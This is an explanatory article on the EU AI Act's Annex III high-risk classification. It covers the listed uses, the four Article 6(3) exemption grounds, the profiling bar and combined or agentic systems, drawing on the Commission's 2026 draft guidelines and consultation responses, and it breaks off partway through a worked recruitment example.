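# Is every AI system used in an Annex III area high-risk under the EU AI Act?

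## The claim, and what Annex III covers

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages that run until August 2028. The Act bans a handful of practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most other AI systems. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. Companies and public bodies may sell and use them in the EU only if the systems meet strict requirements. Much of the high-risk group comes from Annex III, a list at the end of the Act that names eight broad areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

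Not every AI system used in one of the eight areas is high-risk, though a quick reading of the list can suggest otherwise. First, Annex III lists particular uses under each area (the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls them "use cases"), and a system without a listed use does not become high-risk merely by belonging to the area. For example, ranking job applicants is a listed use, but forecasting how many desks an office will need next year is not, even if the same personnel department uses software for both. Second, Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have a listed use but do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

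### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The Act makes the provider responsible for classifying an AI system. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their authority in a professional capacity. A firm that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. Both definitions are in Article 3, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 3 also defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider means it for, including the context and conditions of that use, as shown by the instructions, marketing and technical documents.

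Classification depends on this purpose. The European Commission says in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the fullest official reading of Article 6 so far, that a provider cannot rule out a high-risk use with a disclaimer alone. Suppose a company advertises a general-purpose assistant as fit for every office task and excludes recruitment only in its terms of service. If the rest of its material invites that use, the Commission would treat recruitment as part of the intended purpose. A deployer can also change a system's classification. An employer that modifies the purpose of a system not previously classified as high-risk, so that it screens applicants, may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25.

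A system can have a listed use before anyone has used it, since the provider must classify it before it goes on the market. It can also have a listed use if a human takes the final decision. The European Commission argues that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. That involvement can matter later, as evidence that the system performs only the kind of limited task that Article 6(3) exempts.

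### What high-risk status means, and the two routes to it

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and give deployers proper instructions. The system must allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling it, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. Deployers must, among other things, follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

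High-risk status does not ban a use, as the European Commission points out in its draft. It does not make the use lawful either, because data protection law or national law may still forbid it. The Act also prohibits some AI in the eight areas. For example, an employer may not use emotion recognition on staff except for medical or safety reasons, and a provider who classifies a prohibited system of this kind as high-risk is applying the wrong part of the Act.

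An AI system can be high-risk under either of two provisions. Article 6(1) covers products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this provision if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Article 6(2) covers the systems in Annex III, and the claim about the eight areas concerns only this provision. A system outside Annex III may therefore still be high-risk under Article 6(1), where the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply.

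### Eight areas and the uses listed under them

The table below summarizes Annex III from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the education-law site Eduverse reproduces in *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

| Area | Listed uses, in short |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote biometric identification; categorising people by sensitive or protected attributes that the system infers; emotion recognition |
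| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Admission and assignment to institutions; evaluation of learning outcomes; the level of education a person can get; detection of cheating in tests |
| 4. Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment | Recruitment and selection; decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, task allocation based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring of performance |
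| 5. Essential private and public services and benefits | Eligibility for essential public benefits; creditworthiness of individuals; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; emergency calls, dispatch and patient triage |
| 6. Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in criminal investigations |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Polygraphs; risks posed by people who enter; examination of asylum, visa and residence applications; identification of people |
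| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Help for judges in researching and applying the law; influence on elections, referenda or voting behaviour |

Annex III has twenty-four lettered points and one unlettered entry, for critical infrastructure. Several points have their own exceptions. For instance, the point on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the one on elections excludes tools that only organise a campaign's logistics. If the area were enough to make a system high-risk, these exceptions would have no effect.

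In critical infrastructure, the only use Annex III lists is as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed that term in July 2026. A system that only optimises performance or improves efficiency, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify as a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety does. So if a waterworks uses AI to reduce its electricity bill, and a fault in the system could not endanger anyone, the system is within the area but outside the listed use.

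The European Commission draws the same distinction in general terms in paragraphs 64 to 66 of its draft guidelines. It describes the areas as broad fields that are especially prone to risk and says that only a limited set of uses within them is high-risk. The list of uses is exhaustive, so neither a provider nor an authority can extend it by analogy. The Commission adds that this spares "the majority of AI systems" in the areas from unnecessary burdens. It gives no count, and the remark is better read as describing how the legislator designed the annex than as a finding about the market.

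The eight areas in Annex III limit where the Commission can expand the list of high-risk uses without a new law, which may be part of the reason people overrate the areas. Under Article 7, the Commission may add or modify listed uses by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but only for systems that are intended for one of these areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of systems already listed. Until the Commission adds a use, Annex III doesn't cover it, even if it falls within one of the areas.

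Three examples from the draft guidelines illustrate the distinction. The first is an automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with the image stored on their passport's chip. The gate uses biometric technology, but the European Commission places it outside the high-risk class because it only checks whether the traveller is the person named in the passport. Point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means finding out who someone is, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The same point expressly excludes one-to-one verification of the kind the gate performs. If the gate simultaneously checks the face against a criminal database, however, the Commission counts it as remote identification.

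Point 5(b) covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, so its wording excludes a system that rates companies from their balance sheets and financial statements. The European Commission's draft would also exclude the assessment of an owner who backs a company's loan, on the reasoning that the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. It would likewise exclude the assessment of an unincorporated business's owner if the system uses only business data, even though the draft says that sole traders count as natural persons. A court might not accept either exclusion. A lender whose system examines the private finances of an owner backing a company's loan would be relying on the draft, since point 5(b) contains no such exception.

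The third example is an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering, as EU law obliges it to do. All five uses listed under point 6, on law enforcement, concern systems used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, or by EU bodies that support them. The firm is meeting its own legal obligation, so in the European Commission's view it acts on its own behalf and its system is not high-risk under point 6. That would change if the police delegated part of an investigation to the firm and the system served one of the listed uses in that work. Point 5(b) would still apply if the firm's software also rated the creditworthiness of individual clients.

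### The exemption, and an older version of the rule

An AI system with a use listed in Annex III is not always high-risk. Article 6(2) provides that "AI systems referred to in Annex III shall be considered to be high-risk", but Article 6(3), in both Eduverse's copy and the original Act, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption requires one of four grounds, which concern narrow procedural tasks, improvements to finished human work, the detection of patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. It is never available to a system that profiles people, and a provider who relies on it must document the assessment and register the system.

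This second error was once true of the proposed law. The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, classified the systems in Annex III as high-risk, with no exemption for those that had little influence on a decision. (The broader claim about areas was wrong even then, since the proposed annex also listed particular uses under each heading.) In its negotiating position of December 2022, the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, introduced an exception for systems with a listed use whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk.

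The European Parliament's version of June 2023 reversed the starting point, making a system with a listed use high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the national authority, which then had three months to object. The compromise the two institutions reached in December 2023 kept the idea of significant risk, tied it to the four grounds, and left the initial judgement to the provider without a waiting period. Explanations of the Act written before these changes may well account for some of the confusion, although nobody seems to have traced how it spread.

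Short summaries are another likely source of the claim. The European Commission's own page on the Act includes among its high-risk uses "AI tools for employment, management of workers and access to self-employment", with CV-sorting software as the example. Taken literally, the phrase covers every AI tool in a personnel office. Other entries in the same list are narrower, covering only "certain" uses in essential services and, in education, systems that may determine a person's access to it. The law firm Arthur Cox, in a table of deadlines, explains Annex III systems as "AI systems in any of the following areas". The wording in the annex is "the AI systems listed in any of the following areas", and without "listed" the phrase covers every AI system in those areas. Both texts shorten the rule while making some other point, and neither really asserts the claim, but either would mislead a reader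 who took the short form for the whole rule.

### The state of the law

The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. For the product route, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by Tristan Marcelin of the Parliament's research service, which updated it in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

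Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will come under them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

The guidelines were late too. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish them, with a comprehensive list of examples. It released a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Business groups objected that the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Masha Borak, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, 2026). According to the compliance-software company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In early December, the May draft was still the current text.

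The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. The European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 6 of the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft still matters in practice because the Commission wrote it partly for the market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the Act. A provider can be more confident in an example that repeats the words of Annex III, such as the passport gate, than in one that rests only on the Commission's reasoning, such as the owner who backs a company loan.

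## The four grounds for exemption

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk). The second subparagraph states that this test "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled" and lists the four grounds. Under the third, a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026) confirms.

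All four grounds depend on whether a system materially influences a decision. The Act defines this in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether human or automated. For example, a tool that converts a scanned payslip into text helps a benefits officer work faster but gives the officer no new reason to grant or refuse the claim, whereas a tool that marks the payslip as suspicious gives the officer a reason to refuse it.

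A provider needs only one of the four grounds, but must be able to show that it applies. The European Commission argues in its draft guidelines that the grounds should be read narrowly, because Article 6(3) is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns clients in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption "could be narrower than many providers anticipate". Another law firm, William Fry, calls the Commission's narrow reading "appropriate".

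### Ground (a): narrow procedural tasks

The first ground covers systems intended "to perform a narrow procedural task". Recital 53 gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and finding duplicates among a large number of applications. By the recital's reasoning, such tasks are too limited to become more dangerous in a sensitive setting.

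The European Commission would also accept systems that change the format, presentation or metadata of information. For example, a school or university could use AI to sort applications by the level of education applied for, because the system takes that level from the form and does not judge whether the applicant is suitable.

The Commission's most detailed example is a visa office system that scans each file, converts it to text, sorts every item by type into fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. That system could be exempt. It would not qualify if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", hid some of them, or commented on the applicant's credibility. Labelling documents by usefulness, unlike sorting them by type, requires a judgement about what matters in the case, and an official who is short of time may never open those labelled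 less useful.

A system that flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them could also qualify. Whether a field is empty is a question of fact, and the applicant can complete the form. Returning the form may cause the applicant a delay, but a task can be procedural even if it affects people.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, wants a looser rule. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asks the Commission to accept sorting into "useful" and "less useful" as a narrow procedural task. One of its examples is a system that classifies whether job applicants have the experience a role requires, where a recruiter sets the criteria and reviews the result.

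BSA's argument is reasonable where the criterion is purely factual, such as whether a driver holds a particular licence. Experience is a harder case. A system that has to decide whether five years in a related trade are enough is doing part of the selection, and Annex III expressly lists the filtering of job applications. The system might also be profiling the applicants, in which case none of the four grounds could exempt it.

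### Ground (b): improvements to finished human work

For the second ground, the European Commission requires that a human has completed an activity, that the activity has led to a result, and that the AI system improves that result. The examples in recital 53 are systems that make modest improvements to the language of existing documents, such as a more professional tone or a closer match to a brand's style.

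The Commission points out that the legislator chose the word "improve" in ground (b) over "review", and concludes that the system may verify or refine the human's work but may not aim at a materially different result. The improvement also should not change the rights, the protection, or the legal or economic position of the people affected. Suppose a manager has finished an employee's annual appraisal. A tool that tidies the prose can qualify under ground (b), but one that changes "meets expectations" to "exceeds expectations" cannot.

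According to the Commission, a system can qualify by improving finished human work, for example by flagging errors or contradictions in it, linking its conclusions to the supporting evidence, or converting approved content into an accessible format. A system that checks a human's decision or plan and provides a substantially different solution does not qualify, because it replaces the work instead of refining it.

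Error-flagging tools fit this scheme less easily than the draft suggests. A tool might detect that a benefits officer has counted a family's income twice. If the officer corrects the mistake and the family becomes eligible, its legal and economic position has changed. An improvement is not supposed to change that position, yet the Commission lists flagging errors as an example of a permitted task. The explanation is probably that the officer made the change, while the tool pointed to an error without proposing a new decision. The Commission does not explain this in its paragraphs on ground (b), and it would help providers if the final version did.

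### Ground (c): patterns in past decisions

The third ground covers systems that detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from those patterns. The system must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". An example in recital 53 is a school using such a system to check marks a teacher has already given for departures from the teacher's usual grading.

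The European Commission also gives the example of a public authority that uses AI to analyse eligibility checks its officials have already completed, for quality assurance and reporting. The system could be exempt as long as it does not propose outcomes on live cases or evaluate staff performance.

Ground (c) allows AI a larger role than the other three do. Systems that rely on grounds (a), (b) and (d) must not influence the substance of a decision. Under ground (c), the system's comparison may lead a human to reconsider or even replace the original assessment. The words "without proper human review" allow this because they rule out only influence that bypasses such a review.

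The Commission sets three limits on this role:

- The human assessment must be complete, with every necessary step taken, before the system becomes involved.
- The system may only compare the decision with earlier ones. It may not derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
- The human review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must take in the elements of the original assessment as well as the system's output.

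For the last of these, the system should give information about a discrepancy, not just flag it. Otherwise a reviewer might change an unusual but correct decision to match the rest.

The same analysis can qualify for the exemption or not, depending on when an official sees it. A system could be exempt if it reports that one office rejected far more claims last year than its neighbours did. If it instead shows an official that similar claims usually fail while a claim is still pending, there is no completed assessment to compare, and its output contributes to the decision.

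### Ground (d): preparatory tasks

The fourth ground covers a task that prepares for an assessment relevant to a listed use. Recital 53 says the system's output must have a very low possible impact on that assessment. Its examples include file-handling tools that index, search, process text and speech, or link data to other sources, and systems that translate initial documents.

According to the European Commission, whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the decision-making process and how close it comes to the final human decision. A preparatory system may supply general information. In the Commission's example, a system gives an official who is deciding on public benefits the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and perhaps internal guidelines. This system could be exempt because it does not analyse the claim. A system that produces a specific recommendation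 or evaluation of the claim could not be exempt, even if the official is free to ignore it.

BSA finds this too vague and asks for "objective thresholds" for material influence that would exclude standard tools, such as those that summarise materials or provide reference documents. The Commission's example already covers much of the work of providing reference documents. Summaries are harder to classify. Recital 53 mentions text processing, which might include them, but a summary of a long asylum interview determines what a busy official reads first, and perhaps what the official reads at all. If it omits one episode of persecution, the outcome may change. A blanket exclusion would cover such summaries too, and BSA's wording offers no way to tell harmless summaries from harmful ones.

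Grounds (a) and (d) overlap and differ mainly in timing. A preparatory task, under ground (d), must come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task, under ground (a), can take place during it if the task is clearly defined and limited in scope. The visa office's filing system works before anyone assesses the application, so both grounds may apply. If an official runs a duplicate check halfway through the assessment, only ground (a) is available. The recitals give translation of the initial documents as an example of ground (d), and a provider relying on that ground need not argue that translation is narrow or procedural.

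### A human in the loop is not enough

A system does not stop being high-risk because a human makes or approves the final decision. The European Commission addresses this in paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft. Human involvement does not change the system's intended purpose, and Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight for every high-risk system, so oversight cannot show that a system falls outside the class. The law firms Freshfields and Addleshaw Goddard read the draft this way.

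The definition of material influence supports the same conclusion, because it covers decision-making "whether human or automated". A ranking of job applicants can influence a recruiter who makes every appointment personally.

The Commission writes that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", but human involvement can help a provider show that the system's task is narrow and procedural, that it is preparatory, or that it only improves finished work. For example, if software puts CVs into a uniform layout and recruiters do all the evaluation, their role supports the claim that the software's task is procedural. If the software scores the CVs, having a recruiter check every score does not make scoring a procedural task.

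Consultation responses to the Commission disagree on this point. According to CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, objects that several examples in the draft guidance wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. It wants more emphasis on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when they are formally responsible for the decision. BSA wants the Commission to confirm that a tool has no material influence if its outputs "require substantive human interpretation".

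BSA's proposal is hard to reconcile with paragraph 71. Almost any score or ranking needs some interpretation, so providers could use the proposal to exempt many of the systems the Commission means to keep in the high-risk class. CDT Europe's complaint is compatible with the general rule in paragraphs 70 and 71. CDT Europe asks the Commission to apply that rule consistently in its examples.

### Is there a separate risk test?

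It is unclear how the general test at the start of Article 6(3) relates to the four grounds, including whether a harmless system that fits none of them can be exempt.

For example, a tool that does not profile anyone might suggest to a judge how a parking rule applies in disputes over small fines. A bad suggestion might cost a driver forty euros. Helping judges apply the law to the facts is a use listed in Annex III. The tool evaluates the case, so its task is not preparatory, and none of the other grounds fits either.

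The European Commission would treat this tool as high-risk. In paragraph 88 of the draft, it describes the grounds as exhaustive and says there is "no separate or independent assessment" of risk besides them, so a provider cannot claim an exemption just because the stakes are low.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reads the provision more openly. It argues that classifying a system under Annex III requires the provider or deployer to assess the concrete risk, and that Article 6(3) lets them exempt the system if it poses no significant risk "in the concrete application". On this reading, the four grounds "indicate" that such a risk is absent, and the Act defines no general criteria. The provider of the parking tool would then have to assess risk as Article 3(2) defines it, by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and could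 argue that the severity is low. An opponent might reply that a fair trial is a fundamental right whatever the size of the fine.

Some of the wording supports reading the four grounds as a non-exhaustive list. Article 6(3) refers to systems that pose no significant risk, "including by" not materially influencing decisions, which implies that there are other ways to pose no significant risk. Recital 53 separately mentions systems that "do not harm those interests substantially". It also states that a lack of material influence "could include" the four situations, and that phrase would be unusual in a closed list.

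The Commission nevertheless has the better argument. The second subparagraph of Article 6(3) ties the general test to the grounds, and the article provides no other way to meet it. Article 6(6) is even stronger evidence, because it allows the Commission to add a ground if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk. That power would have little purpose if all such systems were already exempt. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot create an exemption that the article lacks. The December 2023 compromise, which tied the significant-risk test to the four grounds, also fits the Commission's reading.

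An open test also has a practical problem, which Gasiola and colleagues raise themselves. They warn that providers and deployers who control how they measure risk may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing methods or adjusting measurable features of their systems to avoid the high-risk class. According to their paper, the Commission has not yet presented a specific method for calculating risk. Four defined grounds leave providers less room for risk hacking than a general question about harm would, although a provider can still stretch a ground.

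No court has ruled on the point. A provider can argue for the open reading, but Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so the provider would need well-documented reasons for departing from them.

Conversely, a system may fit a ground but still influence decisions. On the plain wording of Article 6(3), meeting one ground is enough for exemption. The European Commission partly accepts this, acknowledging that "certain risks might remain" with an exempt system. But it also says that the grounds must be read in light of the opening test, under which the system should not materially influence the outcome. According to CADE Project's summary, CDT Europe takes the firmer position that systems with a material influence should remain high-risk even if they appear to meet a ground.

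In most cases the two approaches lead to the same result, because the Commission already considers material influence in defining the grounds. Under its draft, a sorting tool that ranks documents does not meet the ground for narrow procedural tasks, and a tool that recommends an outcome does not meet the ground for preparatory work.

The approaches diverge on ground (c), which expressly allows a system to influence a completed assessment after proper human review. If material influence were a separate bar, a tool that checks past decisions would lose its exemption as soon as it led an official to correct one. Hardly anyone would have a reason to build a tool that qualified. Material influence therefore makes more sense as a guide to reading the grounds than as a fifth condition. (Two separate limits do exclude some systems that meet a ground. One is the rule on profiling, and the other, in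 the Commission's view, applies to a system that forms part of a larger one with a material influence on individual decisions.)

The Commission can change the grounds by delegated act, without a new law. It may add or modify grounds under Article 6(6), and Article 6(7) requires it to delete a ground if there is concrete and reliable evidence that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. Under Article 6(8), no amendment may reduce the overall level of protection. At the end of July 2026, the four original grounds were still in place. On the Commission's reading, the provider of the parking tool would have to persuade the Commission to add a ground for low-stakes cases, and would need evidence about real systems to do so.

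## Where the exemption stops: profiling and combined systems

A system can meet one of the four grounds for exemption and still be high-risk. Under the third subparagraph of Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can never be exempt if it profiles people. The European Commission's draft adds that a system loses the exemption if it is part of a larger one that materially influences decisions about individuals. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) calls these the two "overarching limitations" on the exemption. The profiling rule is in the Act itself, so only a new law could remove it, but the rule on combined systems is the Commission's interpretation, which a court could reject.

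### What counts as profiling

The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In paragraphs 109 to 112 of the draft, the European Commission divides that definition into three elements, all of which must be present:

- automated processing
- of personal data
- with the objective of evaluating personal aspects of a human being.

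Every AI system meets the first element, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether its purpose is to evaluate someone. According to the Commission, an evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement, such as one about a person's performance at work, economic situation, health, interests or reliability.

Most systems with a listed use process personal data, so the third element usually decides whether they perform profiling. In the draft's employment chapter, one tool schedules job interviews and records that a candidate needs a sign language interpreter. Another checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Both handle personal data, but neither evaluates the candidate, and the Commission would exempt them as narrow procedural tasks. The Commission treats a background check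 that turns employment gaps, debts and online activity into a risk score as profiling, because it does evaluate the candidate.

The draft also tests the definition on a system that helps customs authorities assess whether incoming goods are likely to break the rules at the border. The system uses container numbers, routing, payment methods and other information about the businesses involved. In the Commission's view this is not profiling, because the system evaluates consignments. Some of the information may well be personal data, for instance if the importer is a sole trader, but the third element is missing. If the system predicted which individual traders were likely to smuggle, it would be evaluating their reliability, and the answer would change. (The example is better at explaining the definition than the exemption. The risk assessments listed under migration and border control concern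 people, so a system that only assesses goods probably has no listed use there and needs no exemption.)

Following guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the Commission says that simply classifying people by age, sex or height "does not necessarily lead to profiling" and that it depends on the purpose. A university that sorts applicants by age to report how many are over thirty draws no conclusion about any of them. If it uses the same age groups to predict who will drop out, it is profiling.

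In another of the draft's examples, a hiring tool looks for departures from a company's earlier recruitment decisions. The tool might fall under ground (c), on patterns in past decisions, but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The Commission concludes that the tool profiles the recruiters and so cannot be exempt, even though they are not the applicants. By contrast, the employment chapter exempts an audit of past hiring decisions that uses anonymised data and assesses neither recruiters nor applicants.

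Evaluating decisions is hard to separate from evaluating the people who made them. Recital 53 gives the example of a school that checks a teacher's marks for departures from the teacher's usual grading. Unusual marks may reflect on the teacher's performance, and if that were enough to count as profiling, the recital's example could hardly ever be exempt. The Commission avoids this result elsewhere in the draft, where it allows an audit of officials' eligibility checks as long as the system does not evaluate staff performance. A provider who relies on ground (c) is therefore safest if the tool reports on decisions without scoring the people who made them. The recruiter example would be more useful if the final guidelines also covered a tool that looks only at a named recruiter's decisions.

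### Profiling without a listed use

The profiling rule takes the exemption away only from systems that Annex III covers, so it does not make every profiling system high-risk. A music service that predicts which songs a listener will enjoy is profiling that listener, but Annex III does not list this use.

Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, even inside the eight Annex III areas. The Commission's draft gives the example of an assistant that analyses jobseekers' skills, experience and expectations and then ranks vacancies for them. This fits the Commission's definition of profiling, but the Commission places the assistant outside point 4(a), on recruitment and selection, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its recommendations. A system without a use listed in Annex III does not need the exemption, so the exemption's bar on profiling does not affect it.

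Some listed uses can never qualify for the exemption because they involve profiling by definition. Point 6(e), for example, covers systems that profile people in criminal investigations. The Commission says that a system that places targeted job advertisements is always high-risk if it relies on profiling, and may be high-risk even without profiling if it meaningfully conditions access to jobs.

### Objections to the Commission's reading

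The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents more than 150 banks and other firms, thinks the Commission reads profiling too broadly. Its *Consultation Response* (2026) proposes that profiling should count only if it "materially influences an individual decision within an Annex III use case". That would make the profiling rule nearly redundant, because a system that materially influences decisions usually fails all four grounds for exemption anyway. Article 6(3) also makes a profiling system with a listed use "always" high-risk.

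AFME also argues that the Court of Justice distinguishes between types of profiling, citing Case C-634/21 on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. The Court does draw a distinction in that case, but it was deciding when a score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR, which does not require that the profiling amount to an automated decision.

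The draft addresses some of AFME's other concerns. AFME does not want labels to count as high-risk when they predict a client's interest in an advertisement or preference for digital contact. Such labels are profiling, but a bank that uses them only for marketing is not using them for a purpose listed in Annex III. AFME notes that the draft excludes customer segmentation for marketing from the point on creditworthiness.

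AFME also asks the Commission to confirm that a tool can process an applicant's financial data and stay exempt if it only extracts, validates or organises facts. Paragraph 112 already supports this, though AFME is right that an example from lending would help. Software that labels bank transactions as rent or groceries organises facts. If it also adds up gambling payments and flags the applicant as a risk, it evaluates the applicant.

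Annex III lists the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals. A model that predicts a customer's medical costs evaluates that customer's health, so it is profiling and cannot be exempt. Even a model that uses only age would probably be profiling under the Commission's purpose test, because the insurer uses age to predict claims. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) sets out the position of the Actuarial Association of Europe, which wants practical guidance on profiling in individual pricing.

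The association would rather have the Commission confirm that mortality tables and other traditional methods are not AI systems, in which case Article 6 would not apply to them. CDT Europe takes the opposite view of linear and logistic regression, arguing, according to CADE Project, that such models can seriously affect people's rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions.

Complaints that the draft's interpretation of profiling is too narrow are hard to find. CDT Europe wants stricter guidelines in several respects, but according to CADE Project, its objections concern the listed uses and material influence. The purpose test is probably the draft's weak spot, if it has one. A provider could describe sorting by age as purely statistical while expecting recruiters to treat age as a sign of stamina. The Commission would presumably answer that the purpose also depends on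 marketing material and the context of use, not just on the provider's description.

### Combined and agentic systems

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft is meant to stop providers from keeping a product out of the high-risk class by splitting it into modules, each with a task small enough to be exempt. If several AI systems have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system. The modules then lose any exemption they would have had on their own.

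Paragraph 75 also covers agentic systems, in which AI components carry out a task through linked actions, often by calling on other software. Their classification depends on whether the linked actions together serve a listed use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent's classification depends on its "application domain, not its architecture". "Domain" is imprecise here, because an agent in a personnel department can be high-risk under Annex III only if it serves a listed use.

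Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. An interview scheduler used alongside a ranking tool should qualify, because the ranking would be the same without it.

Paragraph 90 is less carefully worded. It repeats the rule on combined systems, then denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Taken literally, that would include an agent's filing module even if the whole agent only filed documents. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, which concerns something else. The intended reference is almost certainly paragraph 75, which applies only when the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. AFME suggests wording that would limit the rule on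 agentic systems to those that materially influence an individual decision in a listed use. That wording would make the final guidelines clearer.

AFME also objects that paragraph 90 would capture tools that extract text from scanned documents or translate it. AFME has a point if the text goes into a credit score, because the tool then contributes to an output that influences the decision. This matters much more to a company that supplies only the text tool than to a provider who sells the complete scoring product, which is high-risk anyway.

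BSA complains that the draft makes the developer of a component responsible for the larger system. This overstates paragraph 75, which classifies the combined system. The provider of that system need not be the company that developed a component. But under paragraph 90 the component itself "will still be classified as high-risk", so BSA's concern has some basis in the text. The Commission could resolve it by confirming that a component sold for general use keeps its own classification.

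AFME gives the borderline example of an agent that prepares credit files for a bank. The agent retrieves documents, extracts facts, identifies missing items, consults internal policies and drafts a credit memo for a human to review. It does not score the applicant or recommend an outcome, and the bank keeps its credit model separate. AFME wants audit logs, access permissions and human approval to count as evidence of separability.

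Logs could help show that nothing from the agent reached the credit model. Human approval is weaker evidence, because high-risk systems also need human oversight. The main difficulty is the memo. If it only assembles income, debts and missing documents, the agent may be doing preparatory work. If it describes the applicant's finances as strained, the agent is evaluating a person's economic situation. That is profiling, so the agent cannot be exempt, even if it is completely separate from the credit model.

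### A recruitment product in four versions

Suppose a provider sells employers a product that processes incoming CVs. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, so each version of the product is high-risk unless the exemption applies.

The first version, which puts CVs into a uniform layout and removes duplicates, can be exempt. Recital 53 mentions both kinds of task, and the draft's employment chapter exempts a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites ground (d), on preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake. Either ground could apply.) The software reads personal data but does not evaluate anyone. However, the provider should restrict deletion to exact copies. If an applicant sends two different CVs and the software chooses between them, the choice affects what the recruiter knows about the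 applicant.

The second version also sorts the CVs by vacancy. If applicants name the job they want and the software files their CVs by that job, it can still be exempt, like the school system that sorts applications by the level applied for. If the software works out which vacancy would suit each applicant, it is high-risk. Judging which job a person could do is profiling, and the Commission also refuses the exemption to a similar system, which employment agencies use to match candidates with vacancies by skills, education and experience.

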